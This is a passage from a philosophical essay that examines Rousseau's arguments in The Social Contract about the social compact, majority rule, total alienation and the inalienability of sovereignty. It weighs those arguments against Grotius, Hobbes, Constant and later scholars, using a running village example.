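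This applies to Grotius's landowner, who lets in settlers one by one if they accept him as ruler. Rousseau could agree that this happens and still deny that the landowner rules a people. But he went too far in denying that people in this position have any public good. After thirty years of sharing a road and a river, the settlers would have one, whether or not they had agreed to anything. They would still lack a way of deciding as a body, and Rousseau needs only this narrower claim for the rest of the chapter.

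### The hundred and the ten

Rousseau called a people's gift of itself "a civil act" that implies public deliberation. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. If a people gives itself to a king, it exists before it makes the gift.
2. The gift is a public decision, so the members need some way of telling what they have decided.
3. Unless they all agree, something must oblige those who voted against the king to accept him.
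4. A majority has no natural right over a minority, so this obligation must come from an agreement.
5. That agreement cannot itself rest on a majority vote, because the same question would arise again. Everyone must have agreed at least once.

Rousseau asked how a hundred men who want a master can vote on behalf of ten who do not. Suppose a hundred out of 110 neighbors, who have never agreed to anything before, promise to obey a master. Even if those promises are valid, the other ten have promised nothing. The hundred can probably force the ten to obey, but force does not create a duty, so the ten are not the master's subjects.

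Now suppose all 110 had earlier agreed to live as one body and accept majority decisions. If the same hundred then vote for the same master, the ten have a reason to obey, because they agreed to the method even though they dislike the result. The vote is the same in both cases, so the earlier agreement must make the difference.

Grotius had a reply to the fourth step in Book II of *On the Law of War and Peace*, where he wrote that in any association the majority naturally has the right of the whole. He reasoned that people who join must want some way of doing business, and that it would be unfair for the smaller number to rule the larger. This is reasonable, but it applies only to people who have already joined an association, so Grotius would still need the earlier agreement. He also limited the rule to the matters for which the association exists. Villagers who unite to manage a well may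 vote on its hours, but not on whom one of them marries. Grotius would therefore have to show that making someone king forever is among the matters for which a people unites.

Rousseau required unanimity only among those who join the social compact. In *Voting*, a chapter of Book IV, he wrote that people who oppose the compact do not prevent it but stay out of it, as "foreigners among citizens". A royalist could accept this, because the hundred who want a master could still form a people and take one, while the ten who do not would keep their liberty.

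Rousseau added that once a state exists, living in its territory counts as consent. In a footnote he limited this to free states, because elsewhere family, property or the lack of a refuge may keep a man in a country against his will. But family and property can hold a man in a self-governing village as firmly as in a kingdom. If staying under a king is not consent because leaving is too difficult, it is hard to see why staying under an assembly is. This is a serious weakness, since Rousseau relies on residence to explain how everyone born after the founding joins the state.

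Few countries could produce a record of a unanimous founding, and Rousseau admitted that people may never have formally stated the terms of the social compact. He thought they accepted them tacitly everywhere. His argument in Book I, Chapter 5 of *The Social Contract* doesn't depend on a record, because it is that anyone who relies on a majority vote must assume an earlier unanimous agreement. But a royalist could answer that if individuals tacitly agreed to become a people, they may also have tacitly agreed to obey a king. Rousseau would then have to object to the content of the second agreement, since they made both in the same way.

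### What Pufendorf and Hobbes could accept

The argument shows that a pact of association must come before any pact of submission. It does not show that a people, once formed, cannot submit. Rousseau argued for that separately in Book II. In one respect the argument even helps Grotius, since an earlier agreement may have given the forty households that voted for the miller a right to choose for the other fifteen, which they would otherwise have lacked.

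Pufendorf could have agreed with almost everything in the chapter, because his first covenant is the kind of agreement Rousseau was asking for. Rousseau was objecting to Grotius, who went straight from a people to its king without explaining how the people came to exist.

The argument does raise some difficulty for Pufendorf, however. If his community can decide by majority to have a king, one may ask why it cannot dismiss him the same way. Pufendorf has to answer that the second covenant took this power away, so his case against deposing kings depends entirely on that covenant. Robert Derathé's *Rousseau et la science politique* (1950), a French study of Rousseau and his predecessors, finds this doctrine flimsy and credits Hobbes's account of the contract with originality and rigor.

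Hobbes avoids Rousseau's argument because in *Leviathan* no people exists before the sovereign that could give itself to anybody. He also had an answer to Rousseau's question of what right a hundred people who want a master have to vote for ten who do not. Hobbes's subjects first covenant to accept the majority's choice, and this covenant is the one unanimous occasion that Rousseau says majority rule requires. Because they have made promises to one another, they are also more than a collection of slaves. Only Rousseau's comparison of a dead ruler's empire to an oak burnt to ashes fits them, since Hobbes admitted that they become a multitude again if the king dies without a successor.

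In his answer to Hobbes in chapter 6, Rousseau wrote that the act of association creates a body with "as many members as the assembly contains votes", and that this body has a will from the start. He therefore agreed with Hobbes that there is no people without a sovereign, but he made the people its own sovereign. Derathé likewise holds that Rousseau's contract agrees with Hobbes's in one sense but differs from it over liberty. Hobbes had described a founding assembly of this kind in *De Cive*, but he thought it had the power to vote itself out of existence, which Rousseau denied.

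### Giving oneself to everybody

Rousseau traced political authority back to a first agreement, which he described as each member's total alienation of himself to the community. One can fairly ask how a man can give himself entirely to his neighbors if he cannot give himself entirely to a king.

Rousseau gave three reasons for thinking that he can:

- Everyone gives up everything, so the terms are the same for all and nobody has an interest in making them harsh.
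- Nobody stands above both the members and the public to settle disputes between them. If a member kept some rights, he would be his own judge about those, and would soon want to be his own judge about everything.
- A man who gives himself to all "gives himself to nobody", because every other member makes him the same gift.

Rousseau's second reason is again that there would be no judge, an argument he now used against the individual. Suppose the tanner reserves the right to do as he likes in his own yard, and waste from it seeps into the village well. He and the village then disagree over whether he may keep doing so. Rousseau was right that somebody has to decide, but he exaggerated the danger that a man who keeps one right will go on to claim every other. The village could appoint judges for such disputes. Rousseau would presumably answer that judges whom the village could not overrule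 would be the real sovereign.

The alienation is also less total than its name suggests. In *The Limits of the Sovereign Power*, the fourth chapter of Book II, Rousseau wrote that each member gives up only what the community needs to control, though the community decides what that is. The tanner completely gives up only the final say on that question. He keeps his yard and holds it more securely, because before the compact he had it only as long as he could keep others out, and now the whole village must help him. A king could offer the tanner the same protection, though, so the added security does not distinguish Rousseau's agreement from Grotius's.

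The third reason does distinguish them, because a king is someone other than the people who give themselves to him. But it raises a puzzle, which Althusser called a "discrepancy" in the contract. *Louis Althusser*, a synopsis of an essay by the French Marxist philosopher, explains that an exchange needs two parties, but the community that receives the gift is just the individuals who make it. Althusser thought that only this discrepancy allowed the otherwise incoherent idea of total alienation to work.

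Someone has to decide to make a gift, so the giver must already exist, but the recipient can come into existence later. A woman can leave her house to a grandchild who has not been born yet. This difference answers a critic who could use chapter 5 to object to chapter 6, arguing that if a people must exist before it can give itself away, a community must exist before it can receive anything. The villagers can promise one another to obey a body that their promises will create.

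Suppose fifty-five people could be ruled either by a miller or by an assembly to which they all belong. A tanner among them would have no part in the miller's decisions, but he would have one vote in fifty-five in the assembly. That vote would give him some control over his own life, though not much. Rousseau conceded in Book III of *The Social Contract* that a citizen in a state of ten thousand has a ten-thousandth of the sovereign authority while being wholly subject to it, and he concluded that liberty shrinks as a state grows.

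### The outvoted

Suppose a village votes, forty to fifteen, that every household must give ten days' work to dig a second well. The terms are the same for everyone, but the fifteen have to dig a well they voted against. Rousseau asked in *Voting* how people in their position can be free.

Rousseau's answer follows from his view that citizens vote on what the common good requires. The fifteen who lost the vote want the common good as citizens, and the count shows that they were mistaken about it. Rousseau argued that if they had won, they would have acted against their own will and so would not have been free.

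Rousseau did not explain why a majority should be the better judge, but the French mathematician Condorcet supplied a reason in 1785. If each of the fifty-five households judges separately and gets such questions right six times in ten, the majority will be right about 93 percent of the time, but if each is right only four times in ten, that falls to about 7 percent. Being outvoted is therefore good evidence of a mistake only when the voters think for themselves, try to answer the question put to them, and are right more often than not.

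Rousseau similarly said that his answer holds only while the majority still has the qualities of the general will. When it does not, he wrote, "whatever side a man may take, liberty is no longer possible".

Suppose forty households outvote the other fifteen and put the village's new well at the top of the hill, where the forty live. The law makes everyone dig for ten days, but only the forty have any use for the water, so it treats the villagers equally only in form. In a note at the end of Book I, Rousseau wrote that under bad governments legal equality is an illusion that keeps the pauper poor. By his own account, the fifteen are not free, and losing the vote does not prove them wrong.

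But the fifteen households have nobody to tell, because the forty can also outvote them on what the community needs and say that the hilltop is the best place to dig. In this respect the fifteen are no better off than subjects whose king bakes half loaves and calls them whole. Unlike those subjects, though, they can argue their case at another meeting and try to win over thirteen more households.

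In *Voting*, Rousseau offered some further protection by proposing that the graver a question is, the closer the vote should come to unanimity, though a majority of one is enough when a decision cannot wait. He named no figures for grave questions. If the village required four-fifths for forced labor, the forty would have fallen four votes short. Under Rousseau's rule, making the miller king for ever would require a nearly unanimous vote, so the forty might have had too few votes for that as well.

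If one of the fifteen refuses to dig, the others may compel him. Rousseau wrote that such a man "will be forced to be free", because the law protects each citizen from depending on any particular person. This makes some sense when the well serves everybody. If strong households could take the water and skip the work, weak ones would be at their mercy. But the phrase poorly describes what happens to a man whose neighbors force him to dig a well for them.

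### Those who act in the name of all

Benjamin Constant, a Swiss-born liberal who settled in Paris soon after the Terror, thought even the equality of the terms was an illusion. In *On the Sovereignty of the People* (1815), he accepted that law must express the general will. But he argued that Rousseau's safeguards hold only while the sovereign consists of every individual, and that the whole people cannot exercise its power itself. Somebody has to act for it, and that person is not in the same position as everybody else. Constant concluded that whoever gives himself to all in fact gives himself "to those who act in the name of all".

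In the village, the man who keeps the tally of days worked can excuse his own brother. Rousseau would reply that the man is only an officer, whom the villagers can dismiss at their next meeting, and that they have kept the power to make laws. In an earlier version of the argument, written in 1806, Constant accuses Rousseau of using "government" so broadly that it includes voters. According to an editorial note, it is hard to see which passage Constant had in mind, since Rousseau defined government as the body that carries out the laws. Rousseau's reply works for fifty-five households that meet every Sunday, but much less well for a country whose citizens seldom meet and cannot watch their officials.

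Constant gives a more troubling example of how the danger arises. Nobody would give a government the right to expel a minority, but people sometimes accept that society as a whole has that right. A government that wants to use it stirs up fear of the minority and then appeals to the nation. A few frightened or hired men answer in the nation's name, and the government gains the power nobody would have given it directly.

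Rousseau's answer in principle, given in *The Limits of the Sovereign Power*, was that the general will cannot pronounce on a particular man. When the Athenians honored or punished people by name, he argued, they were acting as magistrates, not as the sovereign. A vote to expel the fifteen households would therefore not be a law. But the forty could pass a law in general terms chosen to fit the fifteen, such as one expelling anybody who refuses to attend the village church.

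Constant wanted to remove the power altogether. He held that citizens have rights of religion, opinion and property that no authority may touch, even if it is "the entire nation minus the citizen it oppresses". On this view, even an earlier agreement would not let the hundred bind the ten in everything, and the hundred could not give a king power over the ten that they lacked themselves. Constant had no final judge to enforce these limits either. He relied on public opinion and on dividing power among several bodies, which would at least let the fifteen complain to more than one of them.

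Constant thought Rousseau's reasoning was "very consistent" but started from a mistake, while other critics had accused Rousseau of inconsistency. In Constant's account, Rousseau created an unlimited power and was then too frightened to put it in anyone's hands, so he declared that the people could not give it away, delegate it or have anyone exercise it as their representative. Constant took this to mean that nobody could use it at all. That conclusion is too strong for a village or a small city, where the people can meet, but Constant's reading is fairer to Rousseau than the charge of inconsistency.

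Scholars disagree about how much protection Rousseau's theory leaves the individual. Derathé regards Rousseau as a disciple of Hobbes in refusing to put constitutional limits on the sovereign. He finds clearly stated limits only in the idea of the general will itself, and he asks what they are worth in practice. Burgio (2024) argues that total alienation and the general will set a standard and do not describe how assemblies behave. If so, the hilltop well is not a counterexample, because the standard allows us to call the vote unjust. But a villager deciding whether to join must hand himself over to the actual assembly, which may not meet that standard.

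The American philosopher Joshua Cohen defends Rousseau by changing what the members give up. Cohen (1986), in *Reflections on Rousseau*, takes Rousseau's basic problem to be what kind of society encourages its members' autonomy. Daniel Little's *Rousseau the democrat* (2010), a review of Cohen's later book on Rousseau, reports his view that Rousseau's citizens undertake to run their community for the common good, with nobody's good counting for more than another's. Little lists four conditions that Cohen thinks a society of the general will must meet:

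- Citizens have separate interests of their own.
- They share an understanding of the common good.
- They put the common good ahead of their own interests.
- They can be reasonably confident that their institutions serve it.

On this reading, the tanner promises to let the common good settle public questions, as long as his own good counts equally. He does not promise to accept whatever a majority decides. The forty who put the well on the hilltop fail the third condition, so they have broken the agreement rather than used a power it gave them. This is the most persuasive defense of total alienation, but the conditions are demanding. Little observes that Rousseau sometimes seems to think only a highly uniform community could meet them. The reading also fits badly with Rousseau's statement that the community alone judges what it needs.

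Rousseau wrote that if the compact is violated, each member "regains his original rights and resumes his natural liberty", a much wider release than Grotius gave a people that had surrendered everything. The fifteen might claim this release after the vote on the hilltop well. But Rousseau had made the alienation total so that no member could be his own judge against the public. If the fifteen may decide for themselves that the forty have broken the compact, they have kept an important right. If only the assembly may decide, the forty will judge their own case, since they outnumber the fifteen.

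## Rousseau in 1762 on the promise simply to obey

Grotius could accept Rousseau's point in Book I of *The Social Contract* that a people must exist before it gives itself to a king, and still reply that once it exists it may do as it likes with itself. Rousseau answered this in *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, the first chapter of Book II.

### Power and will

Rousseau begins the chapter with the purpose of the state. He thought people needed societies because their interests clash, but could form them only because some of their interests agree. This common interest ties them together, so he concluded that it alone should guide their government. Only the general will aims at the common interest, so only it can direct the state.

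Rousseau then defined sovereignty as the exercise of the general will. Grotius had treated supreme power as a right, which one holder can transfer to another. Rousseau's definition makes sovereignty an activity, which cannot be transferred.

Rousseau's argument depends heavily on this definition, which Grotius need not have accepted. If sovereignty is the right to give the last order, it seems to pass from a king to his son when the son succeeds him. Rousseau would say that only power has passed, because "the power indeed may be transmitted, but not the will". The villagers can give the miller the key to the well, the common purse and command of the constables, but not their judgment of what is good for the village. If he uses the key badly, they will still think so, even when they can do nothing about it.

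A people can hand over a great deal of power on these terms. In the next chapter, Rousseau argued that even declaring war is not an act of sovereignty, since it only applies the law to a particular case. But he would not let anyone make laws in the people's place, because a will, he wrote in Book III, "is either the same, or other". He concluded that the English were free only while electing their parliament.

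Douglass (2013), in *Rousseau's Critique of Representative Sovereignty*, argues that Rousseau opposed representatives on principle and was answering Hobbes, though readers have often taken his objection to be a practical one. The opening of Book II supports Douglass's view, because nothing in it depends on the size of the state or the honesty of its deputies.

### An agreement nobody can guarantee

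Rousseau allowed that a particular will, such as a king's, may agree with the general will on some point. But he thought the agreement could not last, because a particular will favors some people over others and the general will tends to equality. This answers a royalist who might say that the people has no need to hand over its will if the king wants the same things.

Suppose the miller is king. He drinks from the village well, so in most years he wants it clean and full, as everyone does. In a dry August, he would like to dam the stream that feeds the well so that his wheel keeps turning. Even if his wishes happened to match the good of the village all his life, Rousseau wrote, this would be the effect "not of art, but of chance", and the village would have no assurance that it would last.

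Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that monarchy itself supplies some assurance, because a king cannot be rich or secure if his subjects are poor and weak. Rousseau answered in Book III of *The Social Contract* that kings would rather have subjects too weak to resist them. His point was roughly that history has many kings of both kinds.

Rousseau's assembly offers no guarantee either, since he admitted that a majority can miss the general will. Its advantage over the miller is that if it puts a well in the wrong place, its members have to fetch the water, and they can meet again and move the well. That is a good reason to prefer an assembly, but it shows only that submitting to a king is unwise and doesn't make the submission void.

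### Today and tomorrow

Rousseau's next argument applies however kings behave. A people may say that it now wills what a certain man wills, "or at least what he says he wills", but it cannot promise to will whatever he wills tomorrow. He argued that it is absurd for a will to bind itself for the future, and that no will has to accept what does not serve its owner's good.

If the miller proposes on Sunday to open the well at seven, the villagers can consider the proposal and agree to it. If they agree now to whatever he will propose next Sunday, they have no proposal to consider yet, so they are agreeing to obey him without having formed an opinion about the well's hours.

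The claim that nobody has to accept what does not benefit him is false as a general rule. A man who has borrowed money must repay it even if he would be better off keeping it. The claim is more plausible for a body that people have formed for a purpose. The officers of a burial club cannot bind it to spend its funds on a horse race by promising to do so, because the members did not join for that. If a people exists for its members' common good, its power to make promises may have similar limits.

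The claim that a will cannot bind itself rests on Book I, chapter 7, where Rousseau argued that the people cannot impose on itself a law it may not break, and so no fundamental law can bind the whole people. A citizen can owe something to the sovereign because he has two roles, as a member of the sovereign and as its subject, but the people as a whole has only one. A promise it makes to itself is like a contract a man makes with himself, which he can release himself from whenever he likes.

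A king is a separate party from the people, so he can refuse to release them from a promise. Rousseau accepted that a people can bind itself to others, since in relation to foreigners it is like an individual and may make treaties. If a village promises the next valley half the water in its stream, it owes the water even if next month's meeting regrets the promise. So Rousseau cannot have meant that a people's promises never bind it in the future.

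Rousseau held that a people can make treaties with outsiders but cannot promise them anything contrary to the act that made it a people, such as giving up a part of itself or submitting to another sovereign. Violating that act would be "self-annihilation; and that which is itself nothing can create nothing". In Rousseau's view, a promise simply to obey dissolves the people that makes it, so no people remains to keep the promise, whereas a village that agrees by treaty to supply water still exists and can deliver it.

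### Two meanings of "dissolves"

Rousseau wrote that if a people promises simply to obey, "by that very act it dissolves itself". He may mean that the people can no longer act or decide as a body, although all its members are still there, or that its members no longer owe anyone obedience.

The chapter supports the reading that the people loses its agency. Rousseau wrote there that the people loses what makes it a people, that there is no longer a sovereign, and that the body politic has ceased to exist. He left what the former members owe to Book III, where he wrote that for the sovereign to bind itself to a master "would be to return to absolute liberty". When a government usurps the sovereign power, he added, the citizens are "forced, but not bound, to obey". He held both that the people loses its agency and that its members are released from obligation, and he seems to have thought that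 the release followed from the loss of agency.

The argument that a people loses its agency by promising simply to obey assumes that a people consists in having a will of its own and that the promise takes this will away. The second assumption looks doubtful. The morning after the vote, the fifty-five households still have their meeting house, bell and opinions. If the tanner can still refuse an order after selling himself, it seems that the village could still refuse one after its vote.

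Grotius had asked why a people may not give up its liberty if one man can give up his. The best answer in *The Social Contract* is that a people exists as a body only because its members have agreed to treat certain decisions as the decisions of all. If they agree that no decision of theirs will ever count again, the people ceases to exist, just as a club does when its members agree never again to meet or act in its name. A man does not exist by agreement, so even if he can promise total obedience, he is still there afterward to keep his word. Grotius himself came close to conceding the point when he wrote that a people under a master's rule is a household and no longer a state.

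For the members to be released, it must also be true that they owed the miller obedience only through the village. This is true of the fifteen households that voted against him. They never promised him anything, and had to accept him only because they had agreed to accept the village's decisions. A royalist could say that the decision outlives the body that made it, as a will takes effect after a death. But a will takes effect because courts enforce it, and the only authority left to enforce the village's last decision is the miller, whose authority is in dispute. If each of the forty who voted for him also gave him a personal promise, the end of the village would not cancel those promises.

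Rousseau never quite said whether the promise simply to obey is void or actually destroys the people that makes it. If a village makes this promise to a miller and the promise is void, the village is still sovereign and may dismiss him at its next meeting. If the promise takes effect, the village no longer exists as a people and can't owe him anything. Grotius's argument fails in both cases, because it requires a people that still exists and owes its king complete obedience.

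Still, it would matter to the villagers whether the promise was void or dissolved the village. A month later, twenty-eight of the fifty-five households might want to remove the miller. If the promise was void, their majority vote removes him and the other twenty-seven must accept it. If the promise dissolved the village, each household may ignore the miller, but the twenty-eight have no right to decide for anyone else until there is a new agreement. Rousseau wanted peoples to be able to dismiss their rulers in an orderly way, which fits a void promise better, but the chapter describes a dissolved people.

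### The silence clause

Rousseau immediately added that a people may consent to a ruler's commands by its silence, provided it could have opposed them. The commands then count as "general wills". He promised to explain this later, and did so in scattered passages of Book III.

In chapter 11 Rousseau wrote that yesterday's law does not bind today, but that the sovereign constantly confirms any law it could repeal but does not. In an earlier draft of the book, quoted by Schweber in *Rousseau's Sovereignty and the Concept of Constitutional Identity*, laws have authority only as long as the people, "being free to revoke them, nevertheless does not do so". Silence therefore gives consent only for the present, so the villagers who let the miller's hours stand today have not agreed to let them stand tomorrow.

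On Rousseau's account, a people stops being a people if it gives up the right to overrule its king, even if he then issues no orders. It may obey him for thirty years without overruling him and still be a people, as long as it keeps that right.

It is hard to know when a people is free to object. Rousseau's example of a people who were not free to do so is the Romans under the decemvirs, ten officials who were elected for a year, kept on for a second, and then tried to stay in power by forbidding the assemblies to meet. Loud agreement can be as misleading as silence. When Otho and Vitellius were rivals for the empire, Roman senators cursed Vitellius while making so much noise that he could not find out who had said what if he won. Rousseau took this kind of unanimity as a sign that citizens have "lost both liberty and will".

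Rousseau's remedy was to hold assemblies on fixed dates, without a summons, so that a ruler could not prevent them without openly breaking the law. Each assembly would begin with separate votes on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave it with the people now running it. If a village votes on these questions every spring and keeps the miller each time, it has consented to him in a much fuller sense than if it were never asked.

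Between the fixed dates for assemblies, the people's silence is weaker evidence of consent, because Rousseau held that any other assembly is unlawful unless the magistrates summon it in the proper form. Geneva, as Colón-Ríos points out in *Rousseau, Theorist of Constituent Power* (2017), once agreed that its general council would meet every five years. A Genevan who disliked an order in the first year could complain to his neighbors, but the people as a body could not lawfully overrule it for another four years unless the magistrates called a meeting.

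Schweber cites an estimate that fewer than 1,600 people belonged to the general council, in a town of 20,000. The rest were not free to oppose anything in the assembly, so by Rousseau's test we cannot infer from their silence whether they agreed.

Even citizens with a vote may keep quiet about something they oppose. Every household in the village might hate the new hours but suppose it was the only one. Champy argues in *The Silent Expression of the General Will* (2020) that for Rousseau a people's silence always means something, because nobody can completely silence a people as a political actor. But silence can mean fear or discouragement as easily as consent, which is why Rousseau needed the two votes.

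The clause also seems to conflict with Rousseau's statement that any law the people has not ratified in person is void, which would mean that silence could not turn a king's order into law. Colón-Ríos resolves most of this conflict by arguing that Rousseau used "law" only for the basic rules of a political system, roughly what we call a constitution, and expected governments to issue many lesser rules by decree. The villagers would have to vote on whether to have a keeper and what he may do, but their silence would be enough to approve his opening hours. The term "general wills" fits such minor rules poorly, but this reading makes better sense of the book than one on which the people must vote on everything.

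### Officers and contracts

A people that obeys its king on conditions has not promised simply to obey. The first chapter of Book II therefore leaves Pufendorf's second covenant standing, at least when the people attaches terms to it. Rousseau attacked that covenant in Book III, chapter 16, where he denied that setting up a government is a contract at all. Rousseau gave four reasons:

- The sovereign cannot place a superior over itself.
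- A contract with particular persons is a particular act, so it cannot be a law or an act of sovereignty.
- Nobody could enforce the contract except whichever party had the force. It would be like giving a man everything one owns, on the understanding that he will return whatever share of it he likes.
- The state has only one contract, the act of association, which excludes any other.

These reasons are not equally good. The first doesn't cover every contract with a ruler, since a keeper whom the villagers hire for five years is not their superior. The third would also count against treaties, which Rousseau allowed. The fourth mostly repeats his conclusion.

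The second is hard to reconcile with the next chapter, where Rousseau says that a people sets up a government by first passing a law that fixes its form and then naming the rulers. Naming them is a particular act, so the people briefly turns itself into a democratic government to do it, much as the House of Commons turns itself into a committee and then reports to itself. If the villagers can act as a government to appoint the miller, they could presumably also do so to sign a contract with him.

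Rousseau could reply that the sovereign may overrule whatever a government signs. This supports a sensible conclusion, though a more limited one than he stated. The village may owe the miller his wages, and perhaps compensation if it dismisses him early, but it does not owe him the office. Rousseau wrote in chapter 18 that rulers are the people's officers, and that the people "can set them up and pull them down when it likes".

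Rousseau was willing to give such officers enormous power for a time. He thought that in an emergency a people may appoint a dictator who silences all the laws. In a passage Colón-Ríos quotes, he says the dictator dominates the legislative authority "but cannot represent it", and can do anything except make laws. Grotius had said a dictator holds sovereignty for six months, but for Rousseau the dictator only suspends the sovereign's authority until the emergency is over.

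In *Considerations on the Government of Poland* (1772), his advice to Polish reformers, Rousseau wrote that Poland would do better with an elected king who had absolute power than with a hereditary king who had almost none. When an elected king died, the nation recovered all its rights before choosing another, whereas a royal family could wear down any legal limits over several generations. Rousseau, then, cared more about the people regularly regaining its power than about the king having little of it. Yet obeying an absolute king for life comes very close to promising simply to obey, and Rousseau did not explain how the Poles would remain a people during a long reign.

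### Ordinary promises

If it is absurd for a will to bind itself for the future, it seems that nobody can promise anything. A cooper who promises on Monday to mend a barrel by Friday is binding his future will. The social contract is also a promise, so Rousseau's objection could undermine his own theory as well as Grotius's.

Taken literally, Rousseau's sentence cannot be defended against this objection. But he had already accepted treaties, and his argument needs only the claim that a people cannot promise away its whole power to decide. The cooper's promise is not of that kind, because on Friday he owes one barrel and is his own master in everything else.

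A critic could point to the soldier who enlists without knowing what orders he will get. His promise is as open as the people's, and we think it binds him. But he serves for a term, under laws that also limit his officers, and he can complain to someone above them. Without these safeguards, we would be much less sure that his promise bound him. Even then he would still exist after making it, whereas a people that promised simply to obey would, if Rousseau is right, cease to be a people.

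Rothwell (2025) questions an assumption that Rousseau shares with many later writers on constitutions, that a real commitment must be one we impose on ourselves. If that assumption is wrong, a people may have commitments it never chose. It may owe its neighbors clean water, for instance, even if it never promised them any. Rothwell's objection weakens any argument that moves from "a people cannot bind itself" to "nothing can bind a people", but it is of little use to Grotius, because he based the king's right on the people's own choice.

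### Constitutions and later majorities

Many constitutions are difficult to amend, so an old majority can frustrate a new one. The American political theorist Stephen Holmes opened his essay *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* with Rousseau's remark about the will putting itself in chains. He then asked why a nation that bases its laws on consent should live under an agreement designed to be hard to change. If Rousseau was right, it seems that such a constitution cannot bind anyone.

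In *Considerations on the Government of Poland*, Rousseau repeated that no law can be irrevocable, but he thought a people may require the same formalities for repealing a law as for passing it. He called this "the only chain with which we can bind the future". He wanted Poland to have very few fundamental laws, each requiring a unanimous vote to pass or repeal. He also considered having a deputy who alone blocked a nearly unanimous decision stand trial six months later and receive either death or public honors for life.

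Schwartzberg (2003), in *Rousseau on Fundamental Law*, reads fundamental laws as enabling the sovereign rather than restraining it. Holmes made a similar point about constitutions in general. He held, as Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, that individuals become a collective agent only once they settle on a way of deciding, and that they cannot decide anything if that method is always open to challenge. A rule about how a group votes is therefore part of what makes it a people, whereas a promise simply to obey ends its voting.

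This answers the objection only in part. Suppose changing the village's rules about the well takes a four-fifths vote, or forty-four households. If forty-three want a change, the other twelve can stop them, perhaps for ever. The voting rule lets the village make decisions, but it also restrains the forty-three, and requiring unanimity would restrain them more. Rousseau could say that the villagers still govern themselves, because everyone has a vote and the twelve may change their minds, but the restraint is still greater than he made it sound.

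The political theorist Jon Elster compared self-binding to the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without swimming to his death. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ordered them not to release him, however much he begged. He bound his later will, and nobody thinks this absurd. Kis points out that Ulysses knew he would be out of his mind when he begged, and that his orders were exact, so the crew only carried out his own decision. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, denied that constitutions enforced by judges have either feature, because a later majority that disagrees with the founders is not mad, and judges have to interpret vague principles for themselves.

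A people that promises simply to obey fits the comparison with Ulysses much less well than one that adopts a constitution, because it gives its ruler no instructions. It is as if Ulysses had told his crew to tie him up, sail wherever they liked and never release him. Kis defends constitutional courts against Waldron by arguing that precise instructions are not necessary, as long as whoever grants an authority keeps adequate control over how it is used. A people that promises simply to obey keeps no such control. So although Kis and Waldron disagree about judges, both would have grounds for rejecting the promise that Rousseau attacked.

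Lawyers have asked the same question about parliaments. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. A legislature with continuing power can make any law at any time, so it can never bind its successors. One with self-embracing power can also permanently limit or abolish its own power. Hart saw no contradiction in either kind. He thought the rule that courts and officials accept determines which kind a parliament has.

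Rousseau's people has continuing power. Hart's distinction shows that this was a choice, and that "absurd" was too strong a word for the alternative. Rousseau needed a moral reason for preferring continuing power. The obvious one is that a people's members change, and later members should have the same authority as earlier ones. Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, agrees that it is undemocratic for one generation to bind its successors irrevocably, but adds that it is arguably just as undemocratic to ignore the people's clear will when it votes to make a law permanent. This objection is fair while the same people are alive and still want the law, but once most of them want it repealed, it is unclear whose will a repeal would ignore.

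### A company that votes to close

The shareholders of a company can validly vote to wind it up, even though the vote ends the body that made it. It seems that a people could likewise promise simply to obey, and that its dissolution would not invalidate the promise.

Rousseau agreed that a people can dissolve itself. If all the citizens met and broke the compact "of one accord", he wrote in *The Social Contract*, nobody could doubt that they had broken it lawfully. He even cited Grotius, who thought that each man may leave his state and recover his natural liberty. Rousseau required unanimity, whereas English company law requires only three-quarters of the votes, and the forty households that chose the miller would have met neither requirement.

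But when a company closes, its shareholders don't owe anyone their labor. If the village dissolves in the same way, the miller is just a neighbor who owns a mill, and the villagers don't owe him their labor.

A better argument for a royalist is that a company can sell its business before it closes, and the buyer keeps what it bought. The village might likewise transfer to the miller its right to command the villagers, and then dissolve. But a company's claims on people are harder to transfer than its looms, which are the same whoever owns them. In one British case, a court transferred a mining company's business to a larger company and then dissolved the first company. The larger company sued one of the old company's miners for missing work. In 1940 the House of Lords held that he had no contract with the larger company, because a worker has the right to choose whom he serves.

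The villagers' duty to obey is more like the miner's contract than the looms. They agreed to obey an assembly in which they all had a vote, and it does not follow that they agreed to obey whomever the assembly might put in its place. The royalist would have to show that the original agreement included this second promise. If it did, and everyone knowingly accepted it, the comparison with a company no longer helps Rousseau, and he has to rely on his argument that no people can promise such a thing.

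### Hobbes's reply

Hobbes had already accepted that a people ceases to exist when it makes a king, but this did not trouble him because he thought the subjects' promises to one another still bound them.

Rousseau could first reply that Hobbes's argument does not defend Grotius. If Hobbes is right, individuals have only made promises to one another, and no people has given itself to the king and continued to exist as his debtor. The comparison with a man who sells himself and then serves his master therefore no longer applies.

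The chapter is less successful against Hobbes's own theory. Hobbes claimed that the villagers can agree to treat the miller's decisions as their own, not that the tanner comes to want whatever the miller wants. Rousseau's villagers do something similar when they treat a majority's decision as the decision of all, including those who voted against it. The fact that a will cannot be transmitted shows at most that the tanner has no part in forming the will he must obey, which Hobbes would have admitted. It does not show that the villagers cannot make such an agreement.

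The end of the village does not release Hobbes's subjects either. The tanner and the cooper have each promised the other to obey the miller, and those promises do not depend on the village's survival. To show that they are void, Rousseau has to return to his arguments in Book I that nobody can promise away his duties to others and that parents cannot promise away their children's liberty. These arguments would free the tanner from wicked orders and his daughter from all orders she has not accepted, but the tanner would still have to obey the miller's other orders.

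Rousseau had a reply to the claim that the dissolution does no harm. He wrote in Book III that when a government takes over the sovereign power, the large state dissolves and a smaller one forms inside it, made up only of the members of the government. To everybody else it is "merely master and tyrant". Hobbes could say that the village still has a state, and Rousseau could agree, but its only members would be the miller and his bailiffs. The tanner and the cooper would just live under its orders. Hobbes thought this was better than a village at war with itself, and the villagers might sometimes agree with him in a dry August, but they could not meet the following week to reverse their decision.

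## Defenders and critics since 1762

Geneva burned *The Social Contract* and *Émile*, Rousseau's book on education, on 19 June 1762 and ordered his arrest, according to the chronology in Baripedia's *Jean-Jacques Rousseau and the new social contract*. The small council declared that the two books tended to destroy the Christian religion and all governments. It gave some explanation of the charge about religion but none of the charge about governments.

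### Tronchin's charge

The public prosecutor, Jean-Robert Tronchin, had explained the political charge to the council in private. He objected that Rousseau regarded the basic laws of every state as always revocable, saw no mutual obligation between rulers and ruled, and treated rulers as tools that a people may change or break when it likes. Jean Fabre reports, in an introduction published by the Société Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1933), that the council kept these submissions in its registers and refused to show them to anyone.

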